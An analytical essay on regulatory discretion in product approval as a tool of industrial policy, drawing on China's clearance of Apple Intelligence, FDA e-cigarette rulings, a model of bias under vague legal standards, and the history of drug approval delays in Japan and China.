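# Regulatory Discretion in AI Approval as a Tool of Industrial Policy

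## Approval before sale and its uses in industrial policy

Governments can favour some firms over others by granting permissions as well as by spending money. When a firm needs approval to sell a product and the legal test is as loose as "safe", officials can approve one applicant in weeks and leave another waiting for years. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the delay had anything to do with the product. Regulators of medicines, telecoms equipment and vehicles have faced suspicions of favouritism for decades, and regulators of artificial intelligence now face them too.

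Apple's AI features are a recent case. In a press release of 28 October, Apple (2024) announced that the first of them were available as a software update in most regions of the world, on devices set to US English. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the list that cleared them on 15 July 2026, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). At the start of December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still reported that the public launch was planned for later that month. Apple caused some of the delay itself, since it began with English and promised Chinese for later. It is hard to establish from outside how much of the rest was due to the regulator, and whether the regulator's motive was caution, bargaining or protection, a difficulty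 that recurs throughout the subject.

### Approval, self-certification and enforcement afterwards

Under pre-market approval, a firm may not sell or release a product until an authority permits it. For example, the manufacturer of a new prescription medicine submits its trial results, and pharmacies cannot stock the drug until the medicines agency approves it.

Most of what people buy does not need approval before sale. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the standard, and the authority checks only afterwards. For example, the CE mark on an electric kettle sold in Europe is applied by the manufacturer, based on its own assessment. After-the-fact enforcement requires even less at the outset. An advertiser can publish a claim about a shampoo without asking anyone, and the authority intervenes only if the claim turns out to be false.

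The categories can overlap. An authority may require a test by an outside laboratory (one form of conformity assessment, which is the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a standard) and leave the rest to the maker. A duty to register can also work as approval if the firm has to wait for the regulator to accept the registration. China's rule for AI services is an example, as it requires companies to register public-facing generative AI with the regulator before releasing it, according to *Apple Clears Regulatory Step for Intelligence Rollout in China* (Chakraborty, 2026). The name of the procedure matters less than whether the product can be on the market if the authority does nothing, which is possible under self-certification or later enforcement but not under approval.

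### Why a gate gives more leverage than a fine

To fine a firm, an authority has to notice the product, collect evidence, identify the rule the firm broke and defend the decision on appeal, while the product stays on sale. When approval is required before sale, the firm cannot sell the product until the authority agrees, and it bears both the burden of proof and the losses from any delay.

A delay in approval can cost a firm more than the risk of a fine. Waiting costs the firm roughly the product's monthly earnings times the number of months the authority takes to decide. The expected cost of a fine is its amount times the chance that the authority brings a case and wins. Suppose a product would earn $10 million a month and the firm faces a one-in-five chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $20 million, which equals two months of waiting, while a year's wait costs $120 million.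 These figures are invented and the estimate is crude. It overstates the loss from waiting if customers simply buy the product later, and understates it if they buy a rival's and stay with it. The authority has to prove something to make a fine more likely, but the wait grows longer without any action on its part.

A regulator can therefore block a product simply by not responding. A refusal normally comes with reasons, which a firm can contest. A request for more data, or no answer at all, gives the firm much less to contest, though some legal systems set deadlines to address this problem.

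Regulators gain further leverage because approval is rarely a single event, and a firm that will need approval again next year has good reason not to complain about its treatment this year. TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026) reported in November that Apple's other platforms would follow the iPhone only after the necessary approvals. Apple also warns customers on its support site that new AI features will stay unavailable in China while it works through regulatory requirements.

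An authority that can refuse approval can also grant it on conditions, such as a local partner, local production or access to data. These conditions need not appear in any statute, because the applicant can offer them as if they were its own idea. The Chinese version of Apple Intelligence uses models from the Chinese firms Alibaba and Baidu, according to a Reuters report summarized in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). Alibaba confirmed its part, but the claim about Baidu rests on an unnamed source. Officials may have wanted a local partner, or Apple may have judged that a Chinese model would be approved more easily, and outsiders cannot tell which.

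This leverage has limits. It depends on how much the firm wants the market, and a company can walk away from a small one. Delay also deprives the country's own buyers of the product, and they may object if they know what they are missing. A large enough fine, imposed reliably enough, will also put more pressure on a firm than a short delay.

### Open tools and a hidden one

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which firms or industries grow, here usually in favour of domestic ones. Its best-known tools are subsidies, tariffs and procurement. A subsidy gives chosen firms money or something worth money. For instance, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that seventeen Chinese city governments pledged vouchers to help AI start-ups pay for computing time. A tariff taxes imports, which raises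 the price of foreign rivals' products. Procurement steers the state's purchases to domestic suppliers. Governments use all three openly, and opponents can find them in budgets, customs schedules or contract awards.

Regulation is also a tool of industrial policy, though fewer people think of it as one. *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, defines AI industrial policy as the investment, regulatory and spending strategies governments use to try to shape national strength in AI. It counts competition policy among the tools, along with tax credits and direct investment.

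A government might prefer a hidden policy tool partly because it costs the government little. A drug agency that takes an extra year to review a foreign drug spends almost nothing extra, and no parliament has to vote on the delay. The applicant and the patients bear the burden.

Delaying an approval is also easier to deny as industrial policy than paying a subsidy. A finance minister cannot plausibly claim that a subsidy to a domestic carmaker was an accident, but an official who has delayed an application can point to an open question in the file, and complicated products nearly always have one.

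Trade law also constrains slow approvals less than it does tariffs. As Aaronson points out, trade agreements let governments depart from their rules to protect public health, privacy or national security. Approval authorities act on the same grounds.

Using approval decisions to covertly favor home firms has drawbacks, which may be why governments still use other tools of industrial policy. It raises no revenue and gives home firms no cash to build factories. Home firms usually need approval too, so a slow authority can also hurt them. Foreign governments can adopt the same practice. An authority that becomes known for bias loses some of the public trust that its safety decisions rely on.

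### Helping, penalizing and choosing

Complaints about favouritism tend not to distinguish between the different aims an official might have. The distinction matters because evidence of each aim would appear in different places.

The usual allegation is that the authority delays foreign applicants to help home firms as a group. If so, foreign applicants should wait longer than domestic applicants with comparable products, more or less regardless of their country, and the length of the delay should have some relation to how long home firms need to catch up.

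A regulator may also delay approval to penalize a particular foreign firm after a dispute, often one with the firm's government over another matter, while approving firms from other foreign countries without trouble. Home industry may gain nothing, since customers can switch to another foreign supplier. Aaronson writes that some officials want to use trade to make another government change its behaviour. China's July 2026 approval list does not fit this pattern very well. Caixin reported that it cleared Apple and Korea's Samsung together with the domestic phone makers Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. But the list does not show how long each company had been waiting.

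Finally, an authority can use approval to favor some domestic firms over others. A government might want one national champion rather than several struggling firms, or might want to weaken a company it considers too powerful. In Aaronson's account, the Chinese Communist Party came to see the market power and social influence of China's own technology giants as a threat in 2019 and 2020. A government with that concern could readily use approval to control which companies release products, and when. This aim gets less attention than the other two, I suspect because the losers are domestic firms with no foreign trade ministry to complain on their behalf.

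### Disguised protection

The most suspicious interpretation is that safety is a pretext, and that the legal standard is deliberately vague about which products will pass so that officials can delay foreign products while domestic rivals improve. This would be de facto discrimination, meaning that a rule neutral on its face results in worse treatment of foreign products.

Governments have ample motive to use approval as industrial policy. Aaronson notes that business leaders and other policymakers press officials to limit the market power of foreign competitors. The AI Now Institute accuses governments of pursuing geopolitical leverage and economic competitiveness while they "cloak those objectives" in vague talk of AI for social good. Some cases also suggest such motives. In 2023 China restricted the export of "important" data without clearly defining the term. European officials complained,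 and some foreign firms still did not understand the definition after a revision in March 2024. MacRumors observed that Apple's Chinese rivals had built AI features into their phones well before Apple could.

A weakness of this reading is that it infers a purpose from a result. Rules often help domestic firms without being written for that purpose, and vague terms confuse those firms too, though they may find it easier to ask officials for clarification.

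The AI Now collection is mostly about money and computing power, and it dates from March 2024, more than two years before the Chinese phone approvals. Where it deals with regulation, it finds governments helping their AI industries by regulating *less*. One contributor, Max von Thun, argues that the wish for European champions led policymakers to undermine the guardrails in the EU's AI Act. Light regulation of that sort helps every company that sells in the market, including foreign ones. To favor home firms in particular, a government needs a step, such as approval before sale, at which it can be lenient with one applicant and strict with another.

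### A real judgement about risk

It is just as possible that the authority's stated reasons are sincere. Medicines agencies require trial data before a drug is sold, and that alone is not a sign of corruption. A regulator could reasonably want to settle questions about a system that talks to hundreds of millions of people, or handles their private messages, before it goes on sale. It may also have reason to question a foreign supplier more closely, because a foreign government has power over that supplier. The standard may be vague for honest reasons too, since legislators writing about a technology that changes every few months may have no better word than "safe".

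Aaronson does not assume bad faith in her article on how governments promote AI through data rules, chip export controls, subsidies and limits on investment. She describes these policies as discriminating "with or without direct intent". One of her examples of unintended discrimination is the EU's privacy law, which is meant to protect privacy but also affects trade. It lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the EU has judged adequate, and by 2024 only fifteen had passed, after a procedure involving the European Commission, a board of data protection authorities and the member states. She makes a similar point about the AI Act's rules on training data for high-risk systems. The rules do not mention nationality, but foreigners could see them as discriminatory because, by her account, most such models are American or Chinese.

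A burden that falls mainly on foreign firms is weak evidence of protectionist intent by itself, because when one or two countries make most of a product, any strict rule about it will look like a rule against them. Sina's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026) reports that 988 generative AI services had completed China's filing procedure by 30 June 2026, which is a small piece of evidence that officials did not create the procedure to target Apple. An authority can still treat one applicant unfairly under a procedure that a thousand others have been through. A sincere worry about security can also be convenient for local industry, in which case the official may never have to decide which of the two motivates the decision.

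### Independence as a declared goal

The remaining interpretation is that slow approval of a foreign system is part of an openly stated policy rather than a disguised one. Many governments say publicly that they want to depend less on foreign technology.

There is plenty of evidence for the goal itself. Aaronson cites China's Document 79, a 2022 directive that orders state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and to report progress every quarter. The EU pursues "open strategic autonomy", and Thierry Breton, then its commissioner for the internal market, promised in 2020 that "European data will be used for European companies in priority". The fears behind such statements have some basis. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, Zhang Yunquan, a Chinese computer scientist and political adviser,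 warned that without its own AI, China might be "sanctioned and suppressed".

Supporters call this "AI sovereignty", which Aaronson quotes one definition as describing as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. She prefers "AI nationalism" because the policies are oriented towards the nation. She worries more that they become "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, the economist Joan Robinson's 1930s term for measures that benefit one country at the expense of others. She thinks they mostly help countries that already have the largest technology firms, and that they reduce trust between governments. She finds that studies conflict on whether the policies help a country innovate.

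Her evidence is of limited use here. She calls her cases selective and incomplete, says that most countries have not adopted such policies, and hardly examines approval before sale. On regulation, she writes that if policymakers can shape rules to benefit local AI competitors, they may hold back other nations' developers. Finding out whether approval authorities do this requires looking at the records of particular regimes.

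A government may announce that it wants home-grown technology and still have no law that lets its safety regulator count a product's foreign origin against it. If the regulator does so anyway, the announcement does not make that decision open. A foreign software company that has read Document 79 knows roughly which customers it will lose and by when, but a company whose application is under review for "safety" does not, and may keep spending money to fix a fault that its product does not have.

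## Where an approving authority's discretion comes from

How far an authority can favour or hold back an applicant depends on its regulatory discretion, the range of decisions it can make on the same facts without being overruled. Whatever officials think of an applicant, they can choose between approval and refusal only if either decision would be upheld on appeal.

An approving authority's discretion usually builds up from several features of the approval procedure rather than from a single clause. These features look like ordinary drafting: a vague test, an unclear scope, no firm deadline, open-ended demands for information, secret criteria, and weak duties to give reasons or face review. American approval of e-cigarettes is a useful case because it has several of these features and a dispute about it reached the Supreme Court, which had to decide how much discretion the agency had.

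### Six sources of discretion

A vague legal standard gives an authority discretion because it does not settle in advance which products pass. Under a 2009 Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA has to weigh the chance that existing users will quit against the chance that non-users will start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025). A sweet-flavoured e-cigarette might draw adults away from cigarettes but also draw teenagers to nicotine. The test does not specify how many adults must switch to outweigh each teenager who starts, so two honest officials could read the same studies and disagree. By January 2025 the FDA had authorized 34 tobacco and menthol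 e-cigarettes and no sweet-flavoured ones. That may be the right outcome, but the wording of the test did not require it. China's requirement that generative AI conform to "core socialist values" gives its officials similar discretion.

An authority has a different kind of discretion when the law leaves open who must apply, because it can pursue one product and ignore another before anyone has assessed either. The 2009 Act named cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, among others, and let the FDA "deem" further products to be covered. The FDA did this for e-cigarettes in 2016, but held off enforcement against those already on sale so that their makers could prepare applications. In April 2020 it announced that it would prioritise enforcement against flavoured cartridges and anything marketed in a way likely to attract minors. Two makers of bottled liquid for refillable devices later argued that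 the FDA had led them to expect different treatment from cartridge makers. The Supreme Court found that the announcement gave them no "safe harbor", so a firm outside the agency's stated priorities could still have its product refused. The scope of AI rules can be just as open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI gave officials sixty days to define "covered frontier model", the term that determines the order's scope.

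Control over timing also gives an authority discretion. A deadline is meant to keep an authority from blocking a product by silence, but it is less effective if the authority can stop the clock. Suppose an authority has 90 days to decide, and the count pauses whenever it asks the applicant a question. If it asks four questions and the firm needs two months to answer each, the decision arrives after about eleven months and still meets the deadline. Meanwhile, a rival who received no questions has been on sale since the third month. Each question may have been reasonable. Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks something like this happened in China. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), he argues that a light registration duty for AI became a licensing regime in effect once regulators began withholding approval until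 the models satisfied them.

An authority can also keep asking for more evidence. Before the e-cigarette deadline of September 2020, the FDA told applicants that it did not expect long-term studies and would look for "valid scientific evidence", but did not specify which studies it needed. Companies applied for more than six million products. In July 2021 the FDA wrote in an internal memorandum that it would probably refuse any application without a randomized trial or a cohort study, which follows the same people over time. A replacement memorandum in August allowed other kinds of study if they reliably compared users of flavoured products with users of tobacco-flavoured ones and measured how many gave up or cut down on cigarettes. In September the FDA refused the two liquid makers' products because the companies had not provided strong evidence that flavours helped more smokers do so than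 tobacco flavour did. The companies had needed to apply a year earlier, when the FDA had given no precise instructions about that comparison.

With AI, such demands could extend beyond safety. Loesel imagines an American review that starts by asking a developer to show that its model has guardrails against building cyber weapons. A later administration might ask the developer why the model disagrees with federal policy.

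If the criteria are secret, an applicant cannot tell whether it has met them, and cannot show that a rival passed on easier terms. Secrecy can have an honest purpose, since publishing a test of hacking ability might help attackers, or help developers train their models to score well on it. This may be why the voluntary American review of frontier models uses a classified benchmark and threshold. But secrecy also makes contact with officials more valuable. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an article on that review in the online national security law forum Just Security, reports that the law firm A&O Shearman found no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who will get early access to models. The firm advised companies to engage "proactively" with the agencies. A large American developer with a Washington office can follow that advice more easily than a start-up or a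 foreign company.

Finally, an authority has more freedom if it does not have to give reasons, or if no court will examine them. E-cigarette makers were entitled to both reasons and court review. A federal appeals court found that the FDA had pulled a "regulatory switcheroo" on two makers of e-cigarette liquid by giving them instructions and then imposing different requirements. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that ruling. According to the legal journalist Amy Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that courts owe agencies "appropriate deference" and may set aside only decisions that are unreasonable or lack a rational basis. An agency may even change its position if it acknowledges the change, explains it and considers how far people had relied on the old one. Alito described the FDA's guidance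 as the work of an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance", but upheld its refusal of the makers' applications on three of the four disputed points. The Court accepted that the FDA could develop its standard case by case as it decided applications.

The fourth point shows that a duty to give reasons can hold an agency to a specific statement it has made. The FDA had told manufacturers that their plans for keeping products away from young people would be "critical", and then did not look at them. It no longer contested that this was a change of position, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the error had affected the outcome. The companies had much less success where the FDA's guidance was vague, because a court can only test an agency's reasons against some standard, and almost any sensible reason will satisfy a standard like "appropriate".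 Developers who join the American frontier-model review have less protection. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the usual disclaimer that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

### Why AI law leans towards vague standards

Vague legal requirements have an economic rationale. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the officials who later judge them. People are also more likely to comply with rules because they can more easily find out what a rule requires.

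Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled, and treats how detailed they are as a separate question. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while officials supply the content of a standard afterwards. When a product needs approval before sale, officials usually do this after the firm has designed, built and tested it. A firm that would willingly have met the requirement may discover it only when the authority refuses the application.

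A rough calculation shows when a rule is worth writing. Suppose a precise rule would cost $10 million to research and draft, and would save the authority and the applicant $50,000 between them on each application. It pays for itself after 200 applications. An authority that receives 100 a year therefore needs the rule to last two years. If the technology makes it obsolete after one, a vague standard is cheaper. (The figures are invented.)

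AI capabilities change fast enough to make this a serious problem. According to Loesel, the Trump administration took office and within hours revoked its predecessor's requirement that AI labs share safety test results. Sixteen months later it was considering a review of its own, apparently because a single model, Anthropic's Mythos, had shown it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities autonomously. Many statutes take longer than that to pass. Lawmakers who had listed the dangerous capabilities at the start of 2025 could easily have set the wrong threshold.

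Tests of AI safety are also immature, so legislators have no reliable measure on which to base a precise legal limit. In a car crash test, engineers fix the speed and the barrier and read the forces from sensors in a dummy, so another laboratory can repeat the test and get much the same numbers. Someone testing an AI model tries only a sample of tasks, and the result can depend on how they word the request, which tools they give the model and how long they let it work. A model that fails to do something dangerous in one test might still succeed with a more skilful tester.

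This argument justifies only part of the discretion that AI regulators have. Immature tests are a good reason for a vague approval standard, and perhaps for requests for evidence that change as the science does. They do not explain why an authority should have no deadline or should not have to give reasons. Governments can set exact time limits even when technology is moving fast. The American order allows the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners. According to press reports cited by Just Security, the length was a major sticking point, and officials cut it from a planned 90 days to soften industry scepticism.

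### How much bias a vague limit can hide

A simple illustrative model shows how vagueness creates room for favouritism. Each product has a risk score, with higher scores meaning more danger, and the legal limit is L. An impartial authority with perfect information would approve everything up to L and refuse everything above it. A court hears appeals, but because the standard is vague, it defers to the authority's decision on any product whose score is within v of L, where v measures how vague the standard is. The authority can therefore approve or refuse any product scoring from L − v to L + v, and its decision will stand.

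Suppose L is 10 and v is 3. The authority must approve products scoring below 7 and refuse those above 13, but it can decide either way in between. It could refuse a foreign product that scores 8, which is within the limit, and approve a home product that scores 12, which is over it. The court would overturn neither decision, although the approved product is four points riskier. At the extremes, the authority could refuse a foreign product at L − v, which is 7, and approve a home product at L + v, which is 13. The room for bias is therefore six points, the width of the vague band. If a clearer standard reduced v to 1, the room for bias would shrink to two points.

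A foreign firm that knows about the bias will aim for a score below 7, while its domestic competitor can stop at 13. Making a product six points safer costs money, so the foreign firm spends more even if the authority never refuses it anything. The bias also hurts buyers, who end up with the home product that scored 12.

The model takes the risk score as given, which gives the authority the benefit of the doubt. The economists Gennaioli and Shleifer point out that trial judges have some freedom to select and describe the facts to which they apply the law, and that a judge's identity begins to matter when they use it. An approving authority has a similar freedom when it decides which tests to run and which results to count. If it can move any score by one point without anyone being able to prove an error, it can record a foreign product's true 6 as a 7 and refuse it, and record a home product's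 true 14 as a 13 and approve it. The gap between the safest foreign product it refuses and the riskiest home product it approves then widens from six points to eight.

The assumption that the court examines approvals as readily as refusals is also generous. A refused applicant has a strong reason to sue, but the rivals and members of the public harmed by an over-lenient approval may have no right to challenge it. Even the right to contest a refusal can be narrow. The Congressional Research Service reports that in a second e-cigarette case, in 2025, the Supreme Court had to decide whether retailers who wanted to stock a refused product could sue, or only its manufacturer. The Court ruled for the retailers by seven votes to two, with the dissenters seeing the procedure as a matter between the manufacturer and the FDA. Where nobody can contest an approval, the band has no upper edge, and the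 authority could approve a home product scoring 20.

The model does not cover delay. A foreign product scoring 4 is safe from refusal, but the authority can still keep it waiting. The model also describes only what a biased authority could get away with, not whether any particular authority is biased.

### The case for letting officials choose

Shavell's *Optimal Discretion in the Application of Rules* (2007) describes a trade-off in giving officials discretion. They can act on information that the rules leave out, but their goals may differ from society's. Some of that information cannot be written into a rule because nobody foresaw it or because it is too particular to one case. For example, a rule requiring every medicine to undergo a trial with 3,000 patients would keep out any treatment for a disease that only 300 people have. Applicants can benefit from loose requirements too. The companies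 in the e-cigarette case felt that the FDA's requirements kept changing, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who joined the ruling, wrote separately that the agency had reasonably given manufacturers flexibility about what evidence would suffice.

The best evidence that officials use discretion well comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the state's environmental regulator, which had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules prescribed and so chose where to send them. The sample was 960 high-polluting plants in three districts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to extra inspections and used the other 479 as a comparison group (research network J-PAL's summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).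 Each treated plant was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The researchers allocated the added visits at random, so the regulator could not choose which treated plants received them.

The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants' compliance improved only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected poor targeting, since the random visits had turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose for itself. To separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of removing the regulator's choice, they built a model of a regulator that sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They estimated the model's key parameters from the experiment. They estimated that when the regulator chooses, half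 the plants get less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations with the model, inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution by three times more than the same number assigned at random, though this result depends on the model being roughly right. The regulator had poor information about which plants polluted, and they found that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

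This strongly supports Shavell's point about information. Officials who know an industry can know things that no rule captures, and taking away their choice wasted much of the extra inspection effort. An approving authority faces a similar problem when it decides which applications to examine closely. The FDA had six million e-cigarette products to assess and could not study each one in depth, and choosing among them at random would probably have worked poorly.

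The result applies much less well to the decision to approve or refuse. Gujarat had numerical limits on pollutant concentrations, so v in the model above was small. The experiment removed the inspectors' choice of which plants to inspect but did not change the test itself. Scrutiny is also less disruptive in Gujarat, where a clean plant loses some time to an unnecessary inspection but keeps operating. Extra scrutiny of an application delays sales even if the authority finds nothing wrong.

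The experiment is also hard to use as a defense of discretion in approvals, because Duflo and colleagues assumed in their model that the regulator aims to reduce pollution as much as it can. That assumption is plausible for a pollution board choosing among local plants, and the heavy targeting of dirty plants fits it. But critics who accuse an approving authority of industrial policy dispute that it shares the public's aim. If they are right, better information and more discretion would also make the authority better at holding back the foreign products that most threaten home firms.

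## How delay shifts a market, and the record in drug approval

A foreign product can lose most of its market while it waits for approval, even if approval is certain. How much the delay helps home firms depends mainly on how quickly that kind of product goes out of date. Medicines go out of date slowly, but their approvals have a long record of delay. Japan and China later relaxed the rules behind those delays, so outsiders can check some of the reasons officials gave.

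### How waiting moves sales

A delayed firm forgoes earnings during the wait and also loses customers to products already on sale. A hospital with patients to treat, for example, can rarely postpone a purchase.

Many of those buyers then stay with their choice because they have trained staff on the product, connected it to other systems or signed a long contract. If 4 per cent of the customers without a supplier chose one each month and nobody ever switched, then after 21 months firms whose products were already on sale would hold 58 per cent of the market, and a newcomer could compete only for the other 42 per cent. Real customers sometimes switch, so this invented example overstates the effect, but a temporary delay can still leave a lasting gap in market share.

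Home firms also learn while the foreign firm is absent. In many industries, the cost of making a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time a manufacturer doubles its total output. If that percentage is 20 and a home firm doubles its total output twice during the delay, its unit cost falls by 36 per cent. Software companies learn more from complaints and usage records than from production. The foreign firm may be learning just as fast from its sales in other countries, so the home firms' advantage matters most when experience elsewhere does not transfer to the home market, as with a local language or a national health system.

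### The share of sales lost

Suppose a product's earning power halves every *h* months, counted from its launch anywhere in the world, because newer products overtake it. If an authority holds it back for *d* months, the firm loses this share of its lifetime sales in that country:

1 − 2^(−d/h)

By the time the product goes on sale, its earning power has fallen to 2^(−d/h) of what it was at launch. It keeps halving at the same rate, so all the firm's later earnings are reduced in the same proportion.

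With an assumed half-life of six months (*h* = 6), meant to represent something like an AI model that competitors soon surpass, a one-month delay costs the firm about 11 per cent of its lifetime sales. A three-month delay costs 29 per cent, and a 21-month delay costs 91 per cent. A drug with twelve years of steady, patent-protected sales ahead of it would lose 21 of its 144 months to a 21-month delay, or about 15 per cent, a loss that drug companies complain about loudly but can survive.

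Both calculations assume that sales reach their full level on the day of approval, that buyers neither wait for the product nor commit to a rival, and that money earned later is worth as much as money earned earlier. The drug figure also assumes that the patent expires on a fixed date, but some countries extend patents to make up for time spent in review.

The loss also depends on how the authority treats newer versions. If the firm releases one every few months, each restoring its earning power, and the authority takes *d* months to review each, the firm is always selling a version *d* months older than it otherwise would. It then loses the same share as before, 29 per cent for a three-month review. After a slow first review, the firm loses much less if the authority clears updates quickly. With 21 months for the first approval and one month for each update, a firm with otherwise steady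 sales loses about 42 per cent over five years. But if a newer version has to join the back of the queue, the firm must choose between selling an old product and starting the wait again.

American trade negotiators made a similar argument to Japan in 1985 about the reagents that laboratories use to test blood and other samples. Products in that market had very short lives, according to the U.S. and Japan MOSS Negotiating Teams' *Report on Medical Equipment and Pharmaceuticals* (1986), and the negotiators said that delay and uncertainty could keep a product off the market altogether. In response, Japan created a separate, simpler approval route for reagents.

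### Japan and trials on Japanese patients

The same talks dealt with a larger obstacle for medicines. Japan's health ministry had historically not accepted foreign clinical data, so a foreign company had to repeat all the required clinical trials in Japan, on Japanese subjects, even if it had tested the drug thoroughly elsewhere. This was one cause of drug lag, the time between a medicine's first approval anywhere and its approval in a given country.

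Drug lag can occur without a protectionist motive. According to *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025), researchers first identified it in 1973 in the United States, where the FDA had become stricter after the thalidomide disaster and reviewed drugs slowly.

In the 1985 talks, the American side complained that foreign firms paid for two sets of trials and reached the market later, while their Japanese competitors paid for one. The Japanese side replied that its system gave everyone an equal opportunity and did not discriminate, overtly or covertly. Both accounts can be true, because the ministry required Japanese trials of every company, but only a company that had already tested its drug abroad had to pay for a second set. Japanese and foreign companies still tend to run different kinds of trials. Between fiscal years 2012 and 2021, Japanese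 companies developed 51.1 per cent of their new drugs with trials only in Japan, while foreign companies used multi-country trials for 54.9 per cent of theirs, according to *Different Development Strategies Affecting Japan's Drug lag between Japan-Based and Foreign-Based Companies* (2024).

Other Japanese rules could let local firms keep control of foreign products after their licences had ended. Until 1975, investment restrictions generally prevented foreign companies from building factories in Japan, so they licensed production to Japanese firms. The approval belonged to the firm that made or imported the drug. A foreign company that later wanted to sell the drug itself needed a new approval. The American negotiators described this as extremely difficult to get without the former partner's cooperation. In 1985 Japan agreed to let firms transfer approvals and to simplify the procedure when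 the former partner objected.

The medical reason for local trials was that Japanese patients might respond differently to a drug, and some do. Hirano, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Surveys/Research Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in Global Drug Development*, examined 74 drugs that nine companies launched in Japan between 2009 and 2019. For 69 of them, the companies and the regulator saw little or no clinically relevant difference, though this group includes drugs with too little data to judge. The other five reached blood levels 1.4 to 1.9 times higher in Japanese or Asian subjects, and Japan approved a different dose for four of them. The starting dose of eltrombopag, a drug for a platelet disorder, is 12.5 mg in Japan and 50 mg elsewhere.

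Hirano and colleagues work for drug companies that would like to skip some Japanese studies, but their figures also give the requirement some support. A company that never tested eltrombopag on Japanese people might have sold it at four times the right starting dose. However, the higher blood levels showed up in phase I studies, which check a drug's safety and dose in a small number of volunteers. This justifies a small local study much better than it justifies repeating every trial. *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs* notes that users of gefitinib, a lung cancer drug, developed a serious lung disease more often in Japan than overseas. A small study could easily miss a side effect like that, but a large local trial or close monitoring after approval might catch it.

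Japan relaxed the rule slowly. In June 1985 the ministry agreed to accept foreign data except where "immunological and ethnic differences" mattered. It put comparative trials, dose-finding tests and tests of how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug in that category. Companies still had to repeat much of their work, since comparative trials usually provide the main proof that a drug works and cost the most. American firms surveyed by the US Congress's auditors for GAO's *U.S.-Japan Trade* (1988) were generally positive about the talks but remained concerned about barriers in Japan's complex health regulations.

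In 2007 the Japanese regulator issued guidance on global trials, single studies that recruit patients in several countries at once. The guidance recommended that companies first run a phase I study on Japanese subjects. Companies surveyed by Hirano and colleagues asked to skip that study for 22 drugs, and the regulator agreed for 13. It refused the rest because it could not estimate their safety for Japanese people from the available data. According to *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia*, the regulator's current guidance allows companies to skip the study if the drug meets a high unmet need or if the regulator can judge the risk to Japanese participants acceptable.

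Slow review is no longer the main problem in Japan. RAPS, a professional society, reported that Japan's agency had the shortest review times of six major authorities in 2024. Japanese approval now typically follows American approval by one to two years. But RAPS also reported that almost half of the US-approved drugs in a study by Shingo Kasahara of Keio University, which covered 2005 to 2022, were still unavailable in Japan at the end of 2024. Lag figures leave these drugs out because they have no Japanese approval date to compare.

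*Why many global drugs never reach Japan* (Sami, 2026) describes gaps that persist although reviews have become faster and Japan's requirements have moved closer to those abroad. Money is probably part of the explanation. Japan's share of the world drug market fell from 12.0 per cent in 2003 to 5.1 per cent in 2022, according to Narukawa's *Positive Trends in the Drug Pricing System in Japan*, so companies have less reason to apply. When the rules eased, the gap closed only for the drugs that companies chose to bring, which suggests that the regulator was not the only cause of Japan's drug lag.

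### China before and after the reforms

Before its reforms, China delayed foreign drugs at several stages. According to Zhu and Zhang, a company needed a separate Chinese trial before it could apply for approval. Su, Liu and colleagues (2022) add in *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* that a company could not start a Chinese trial of an imported drug until the drug had reached phase II, the middle stage of testing. The drug also typically needed approval in another country before the company could apply in China. Imported drugs could therefore rarely reach Chinese patients at the same time as patients elsewhere.

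New drug applications then waited an average of 12.3 months for review to begin because the agency had too few staff. The backlog of trial and marketing applications peaked at 22,000 in September 2015. A year earlier, the agency had added another approval step for imported drugs, even those whose global trials had included Chinese patients. Su and colleagues write that this step was widely considered purely bureaucratic. The median lag for imported drugs rose from 5.1 years in 2011–2013 to 7.2 years in 2014–2016.

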